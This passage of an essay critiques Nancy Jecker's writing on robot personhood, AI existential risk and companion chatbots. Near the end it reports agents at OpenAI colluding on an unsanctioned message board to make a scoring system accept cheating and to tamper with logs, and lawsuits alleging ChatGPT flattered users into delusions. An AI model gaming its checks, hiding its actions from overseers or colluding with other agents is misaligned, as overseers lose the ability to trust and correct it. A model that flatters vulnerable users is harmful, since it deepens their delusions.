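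Adam comes from *Machines Like Me* by Ian McEwan, whom the authors misname "McKeown". He lives with Charlie and Charlie's girlfriend, Miranda, and earns them a lot of money by trading online. After a friend of Miranda's was raped and killed herself, Miranda lied in court to get the rapist convicted. Adam reports Miranda to the authorities and gives the money to charity. She goes to prison, and the couple's plan to adopt a small boy is in danger. Charlie hits Adam on the head with a hammer. The novel's Alan Turing, who is still alive in the 1980s, tells Charlie that Adam was sentient.

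The authors compare three standards of personhood:

| Standard | What makes a person | Klara | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | Relating well to people, and social virtues such as kindness | Yes | No |
| Kantian | Rationality and moral reasoning, with sentience | Unclear | Yes |
| Utilitarian | The ability to feel pleasure and pain | Unclear | Yes |

They still see Adam as more than an object, because any being with a place in a community deserves some respect. The community may switch off a dangerous robot, but Charlie was wrong to attack Adam in a rage.

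One objection is that Klara may only behave as if she cared. Jecker and Atuire reply that nobody understands consciousness well enough to use it as a test, and that many traditions respect things that have no feelings, including ancestors and ecosystems. But these examples only show that something can matter without being conscious, not that it can be a person.

Another difficulty is that Klara ends the novel in a junkyard. If she is a person, leaving her there seems gravely wrong, yet the authors describe the scene mainly as proof of how well she served Josie.

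They are also unclear about rationality. In their text, relating to others and having social virtues are together enough for personhood, and they suggest that Klara could still be a person if she were far less intelligent. Yet their summary table lists rationality as necessary under ubuntu. Both claims can be true only if nobody can relate well to others without being rational. They consider a similar idea, that thinking may turn out to be necessary for virtues such as kindness. If they accept it, they risk excluding some of the people with cognitive disabilities whose exclusion they criticised.

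### Whom to save

Suppose someone can save either Klara, a robot, or Josie, a human. Jecker and Atuire think that both humans and robots should save Josie, other things being equal. They then imagine Klara-Q+, a robot that relates to Josie better than any human could. They consider whether to rank Klara-Q+ below, equal to or above humans, and choose below.

This does not follow from their standard. They write that moral status indicates how well a being can commune with humans and show them social virtues, and Klara-Q+ does this best. They explain that they judge from a human standpoint. But the standard already reflects that standpoint, since it counts only relationships with humans, and Klara-Q+ still ranks highest.

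They could appeal to partiality instead. A mother may save her own child before a stranger's without thinking that the other child matters less. The authors come close to this argument when they cite the philosopher Jeff McMahan on the "tie of birth" between humans. But partiality would explain only why humans may save other humans. It would not lower Klara-Q+'s moral status or give robots a reason to save humans first. The authors reject an appeal to the "human family" because it would let robots favour other robots.

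They allow exceptions to the rule. Given a choice between Klara and an unreformable Adolf Hitler, they would save Klara.

In *The African Relational Account of Social Robots* (2022), John-Stewart Gordon asked whether this approach was a step back. He was inclined to think that robots like those in the novels would be entitled to personhood, though perhaps only in the distant future. He objected that Adam clearly is a person and acted well, because lying is wrong even when exposing the lie hurts a family. If ubuntu excludes Adam, he argued, that counts against ubuntu. He also found it arbitrary to prefer a robot to a perpetrator of genocide but not to someone who has killed fewer people. He thought that choosing a human over a robot that scores equally well is simply favouring one's own species.

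Jecker, Atuire and Ajei (2022), in *Two Steps Forward*, replied that Adam had betrayed the family that took him in, without giving them a chance to discuss what he planned to do. They defended Miranda's lie as an attempt to stop a man who had raped and murdered her friend, although in their first paper they wrote that the friend had killed herself. Gordon's argument is stronger. Ubuntu is about a whole community, not just a household, and Adam gave his earnings to charity and exposed a crime against the courts. Jecker, Atuire and Ajei also say that a robot that helps humans commit heinous crimes is not a person, however close the robot and the humans are. They therefore need to explain when loyalty stops being a virtue and becomes complicity.

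Jecker and colleagues answered that they favour saving humans first because they are human themselves, and that aliens might reasonably judge differently. A robot might too, so this answer again gives robots no reason to put humans first.

Their answer about Hitler creates a larger problem. They now say they would save Klara because she is a person and he is not. But on the view they take from Menkiti, a newborn baby is not yet a full person either. By the same reasoning, someone should save Klara before the baby. They do say that every human remains an object of moral concern, but they need a stronger protection than that.

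### Emergent persons

Jecker and Atuire developed their ideas into a book, *What Is a Person?* (2025), and now call their view "emergent personhood". In philosophy, an emergent property belongs to a whole but not to its individual parts, as water is wet although no single molecule is. On this view, personhood arises from relationships and is not something inside an individual. This fits what Klara says about Josie, and it explains why taking a robot apart would not settle whether it is a person.

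The view has drawn criticism. The University of Washington lists a discussion of the book in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, with a 2025 reply by Jecker and Atuire, and a further response to critics forthcoming in the *Journal of Medicine and Philosophy*.

An account that bases personhood on relationships has to explain what happens when they end. Li Wei's wife is dead and his friends no longer visit. If his personhood depended on his present relationships, he would be losing it just when he most needed others to respect it. But if past relationships are enough, Klara is still a person in the junkyard.

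Jecker's 2025 chapter, "Person, Not Thing: A Relational Path to Personhood for Social Robots", is the furthest she has moved from her 2021 position. In 2021 she argued only that people could wrong a robot, which requires the robot to have some moral status but not personhood. The chapter's title also distinguishes persons from things more sharply than the 2022 paper, in which Adam was neither a person nor a mere thing.

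Liu and Wang (2026), in *Research on the moral status of social robots based on relational continuity*, propose a different relational standard, which judges a robot by how irreplaceable it is in people's social lives. They would assess how deeply the robot is embedded in people's interactions, how much people depend on it and how attached they are to it. This avoids deciding whether a robot is truly kind. But a company could then raise its product's moral status by making customers unable to do without it. Jecker's requirement of social virtue at least gives a reason to deny personhood to a robot that exploits the people who love it.

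## What does Jecker say about the dangers of AI, from extinction to chatbots?

In 2023 technology leaders drew attention to a much larger danger than a robot that exploits its owner's affection. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on extreme risks, called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Leaders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

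Jecker responded with Atuire, Bélisle-Pipon, Ravitsky and the bioethicist Anita Ho in *AI and the falling sky* (2024), which begins with a Buddhist tale about a hare. When a fruit falls on its head, the hare decides that the earth is ending, and its panic starts a stampede, which a lion stops before the animals run into the sea. Jecker and her colleagues want people to take the risk of extinction seriously alongside other ethical concerns, including the harm AI already does, although the tale suggests that the danger is imaginary.

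### Who is raising the alarm?

The authors use "X-Risk" to mean existential risk. They borrow their definition from Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who call a threat existential if it could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its quality of life. A brutal dictatorship that humans survived but nobody could ever overthrow might therefore qualify.

Many of the most prominent warnings come from people who profit from AI, such as Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Jecker and her co-authors see this as a conflict of interest, in which a secondary interest tends to bias judgement about a primary one. They cite a Stanford report which found that authors with industry ties published 71 per cent more on AI ethics than academics did between 2014 and 2022. Jecker was blunter in the University of Washington's press release, *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from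 risks AI poses today*, saying that people in the industry lack formal training in ethics and "shouldn't lead ethics debates in the public square".

This is a good reason to stop companies from running the debate, but it does little to discredit this particular warning, because sellers are usually tempted to play down the dangers of their products. The press release suggests that technology leaders know that fear of a distant calamity can hide present harms. That may be true of some of them, but it does not explain why others agree. Price (2024) points out in *Big bang, low bar* that many leading university scientists, including Stuart Russell at Berkeley, share the concern.

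### Longtermism and people who never exist

The authors also criticise longtermists. The philosopher William MacAskill defines longtermism as the view that making the distant future go better is one of the most important moral tasks people now face. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible on the best available evidence. Longtermists argue that far more people may live in the future than are alive today, so preventing extinction could do more good than anything else. MacAskill also asks readers to imagine living through every human life, past and future, and to consider what they would then want people to do now.

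Jecker and colleagues worry that this reasoning could justify sacrificing the rights of living people to prevent a prophesied disaster. They also doubt that longtermists can speak for all humanity, citing *Time* magazine's description of the typical effective altruist as a white male graduate in his twenties from North America or Europe. They see the utilitarian ethics behind longtermism as characteristically Western. They read ubuntu as permitting some partiality towards people alive now, much as someone may put family first.

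The worry about sacrifice is serious, but it applies to strong forms of longtermism, not to every effort to prevent extinction. A movement's membership may explain what it overlooks, but cannot prove its conclusion false. The authors appeal to ubuntu, but they also cite the philosopher Kevin Behrens, who finds in African thought a community that spans past, present and future generations. If future people belong to the family, putting family first does not clearly favour the living.

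MacAskill compares longtermists to abolitionists and feminists, whom later generations thanked. The authors reply that those reformers helped people of their own time and the next generation. If AI ends humanity, the people who would have lived later will never exist, and nobody wrongs them by preventing their existence. This differs from the nonidentity problem in Jecker's early work, where the child does come to exist.

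The reply leaves out everyone who is alive when the disaster happens. Price compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned against the launch. An AI that wiped out humanity today would kill about eight billion people, and each of them would have a complaint that does not depend on longtermism. The reply also does not cover the other half of the authors' definition of AI X-Risk, a permanently worse future, because people would exist to suffer it. The authors say that society can take AI X-Risk seriously without assuming that longtermism is the best response, but most of their argument is against longtermism. The plainest reason for preventing extinction is that people do not want to die, and someone who rejected longtermism completely would still have that reason.

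### Are other threats just as likely?

The authors compare AI with nuclear and biological weapons, climate change and drug-resistant infections. They call it "a plausible assumption" that these threats are at least as likely as AI to become existential. If so, they argue, it would be inconsistent to halt AI development while doing little about the others.

They offer no estimates for the assumption, and their examples mostly don't meet their own definition. They write that weapons could kill millions and that extreme weather could destroy whole communities, but humanity would survive such events. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom they quote on future generations, had estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in ten from AI, compared with one in a thousand each from nuclear war and climate change. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives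 about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction.

These figures are educated guesses. The authors rightly note that AI has no equivalent of the records used to estimate asteroid strikes. But not knowing the odds does not make them equal, and Price argues that the worse an outcome is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggests using the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a crude limit on acceptable risk. A 5 per cent risk is 500,000 times higher. His principle could forbid almost anything if someone claimed a tiny chance of a big enough disaster, but he replies that the claimed odds for AI are far from tiny.

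Even if all the threats were equally likely, society could remove the inconsistency by doing more about nuclear weapons instead of less about AI. Some of the authors' own proposals point that way. They use a formula from hazard analysis:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

A safety culture reduces the hazard, building in safety early reduces exposure, and preparing for crises reduces vulnerability. They also recommend international solidarity, which could help with several threats at once.

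### What people might lose by slowing down

Jecker and her co-authors call AI's largest possible benefits "X-Benefits". Their main example is DeepMind's AlphaFold, which can predict the shapes of proteins and so may speed up drug discovery. AI also helped researchers find two antibiotics, halicin in 2020 and abaucin in 2023, that kill some bacteria resistant to older drugs. The authors think such benefits are at least as likely as X-Risks, and that slowing AI would delay the benefits.

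Some patients will die waiting if there is a delay. But comparing likelihoods is not enough, because the outcomes differ so much in size. Extinction is permanent, whereas a society that waits ten years for a drug can still have it.

Jecker had already examined the balance between risks and benefits in 2022, when she and Eisuke Nakazawa wrote about differences between East and West in international guidance on AI and robotics. In 2024, Jecker and colleagues summarised the earlier paper as arguing that guidance focused on preventing harm may express Western values more than those of the Far East. They also cited a 2023 Ipsos survey in which people were most nervous about AI in mainly English-speaking countries and least nervous in Japan, Korea and Eastern Europe. The Eastern European result suggests that this is more than a difference between West and Far East, and people's nervousness is weak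 evidence of how dangerous AI is.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The last part of the authors' case concerns harms that are already happening. They discuss five kinds:

- **Bias:** in a preliminary study, GPT-4's diagnoses and treatment recommendations varied with a patient's race or gender.
- **False information:** in 2023 an American court fined a lawyer $5,000 for a brief that cited non-existent cases generated by ChatGPT.
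- **Lost creative work:** AI-generated books, songs and paintings could crowd out human ones.
- **Misinformation:** faked campaign videos can mislead voters.
- **Threats to privacy:** AI can help hackers get past passwords, although it can also improve encryption.

People can also lose out because an AI system has no data about them. The authors cite a 2018 estimate that an average American household can generate a data point every six seconds, while one in Mozambique generates none.

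Their central claim is that talk of X-Risk diverts attention from these problems, but one piece of their own evidence counts against this. They cite a 2023 *Nature* poll of 1,600 scientists, most of whom worried about near-term problems such as bias and fraud even after a year of headlines about the end of the world. The poll was about AI in science, however, so it could not show how those scientists ranked extinction.

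Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers then asked participants how capable they thought AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious they thought those outcomes were.

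The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. People still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The main exception was in the second experiment, where readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment.

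These results count against the idea that people can worry about only one danger of AI at a time. The more important claim is about how years of such coverage affect newspapers, legislators and funders. The results do not test that claim, and Jecker and colleagues give no direct evidence for it. Another response to their paper argued that X-Risk attracts attention but not matching resources. If so, it may not be taking much money from anything else.

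### The blog post, the commentaries and the reply

Jecker and her four co-authors were less balanced when they wrote for a wider audience. Their paper contains some mockery, but in its conclusion they call for a "wide-angle lens" that includes X-Risk. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, their blog post about the paper, they write of "doomsayers" and "catastrophizing" and say that the remedy is not to look to the distant future. They grant that future people count, but leave out the advice to take X-Risk seriously. In the press release, "spotlight-seeking luminaries" are accused of monopolising the discussion. Jecker also praises an AI research partnership between her university and the University of Tsukuba, with money from Amazon and Nvidia, which is in some tension with her warning about conflicts of interest.

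The *Journal of Medical Ethics* printed commentaries on the paper in the same December 2024 issue. Tumilty (2024), in *A Sleight of Hand*, agreed with the original paper and went further. She wrote that longtermists let uncertain benefits to a limitless number of future people outweigh concrete harms to living ones, and called this "a nifty trick" because it often seems to serve their own status and profit. Law, Syropoulos and Earp (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk and Equity*, also warned that extreme longtermism could permit harming people today. But they proposed a "multigenerational bioethics" that would consider present needs and future risks together rather than as rivals, which is close to the original paper's recommendation.

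Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) had already published their reply online in September. Its title, *Stoking fears of AI X-Risk (while forgetting justice here and now)*, is closer to the blog post than to the paper's conclusion. The University of Washington's list of Jecker's publications includes no later article on X-Risk, so she does not seem to have returned to the subject.

Events in 2026 have made loss of control look less remote. Jecker and her co-authors had relied on a 2008 statement by Bostrom and Ćirković that AI was not an imminent catastrophic risk. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) describes the six days that three investigators, two of them from METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent at OpenAI studying what had happened.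 Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, reported that about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments had used an unsanctioned message board. The agents worked together for days to make a scoring system accept cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. They had coordinated to get around human controls, though this was a long way from threatening humanity.

Present harms have grown more serious too. In October 2026 eight American states sued OpenAI (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for young users. The states complained about both hacking agents and harm to children, according to Fortune's *States sue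 OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), so worrying about one had not stopped them from worrying about the other.

Bad medical advice would count as false information under the 2024 paper's five categories, but none of them quite fits a chatbot that wins someone's trust and then encourages a delusion. Jecker was discussing the risks of that kind of relationship elsewhere.

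### From robot friends to digital humans

In January 2024 Jecker published *Digital Humans to Combat Loneliness and Social Isolation*, a paper on "digital humans", AI characters with a human appearance that can keep lonely people company. One of her co-authors was Robert Sparrow, who had criticised her argument for sex robots three years earlier. Jecker, Sparrow and colleagues (2024) consider the evidence for and against such companions and propose public health policies to address five concerns: that digital humans will replace people, offer inferior relationships, reproduce bias, be distributed unfairly and expose private data.

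Jecker also wrote about robots and loneliness with Zohar Lederman, who had worked on the digital humans paper. Kukla, in *Editor's Note*, explains that the two distinguish several kinds of loneliness. Many are a lack of something people get from other people, and robots can meet only some of those needs. A robot that plays cards may be what Li Wei, the widower in Jecker's earlier example, needs if he is bored in the afternoons. But if he misses his daughter, the robot will not bring her back, and it may make her feel less guilty about staying away.

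Jecker is more cautious in these papers than in her robot papers of 2020 and 2021. In those earlier papers she argued that societies may have a duty to provide robot companions, and that it hardly mattered whether a friendbot was really a friend. By 2024 she and her co-authors were treating inferior relationships as a problem for public policy. Sparrow has since become much more critical. Monash University's *AI imaginary friends no substitute for human connection* describes research he led, which finds digital companions "profoundly unethical" and warns that they could increase isolation. Jecker has not gone that far. In 2026 she and three co-authors, including Nakazawa, published an article on improving mental-health chatbots and robots, rather than banning them, by designing them to be "Culturally Competent and People-Centered", as its title puts it.

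Cultural competence would help a chatbot avoid misreading grief or shame, which people express differently in different places. But it would not prevent the failure the states allege, because a chatbot fluent in a user's language and customs could still agree with his delusions. Designers also need to make chatbots that will disagree with users.

### Copies of the dying and the dead

Jecker has also written about AI copies of particular people. *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension* (2024), which she wrote with Iglesias, Earp, Savulescu and others, considers whether a language model trained further on data about one individual could in some sense extend that person after the body has died. This idea is much bolder than anything in the papers on loneliness.

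Her later work on the subject is more practical. In *What might Confucius say?*, Jecker, Nie and Ho (2026) use Confucian ethics to assess the use of copies of patients who are newly dead, dying or in a coma to support their families. They also consider using a comatose patient's copy to predict what treatment the patient would want. They set ethical benchmarks for these tools and recommend proceeding with caution.

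There is good reason for caution in the coma case. Suppose a man's emails and messages go into a model, and his wife asks it whether he would want to stay on a ventilator. If he never wrote about ventilators, the answer will be a guess based on his general outlook or on what people like him have said. Because the model would sound like her husband, she might mistake its guess for his decision, which would be less likely if the same guess came from a doctor.
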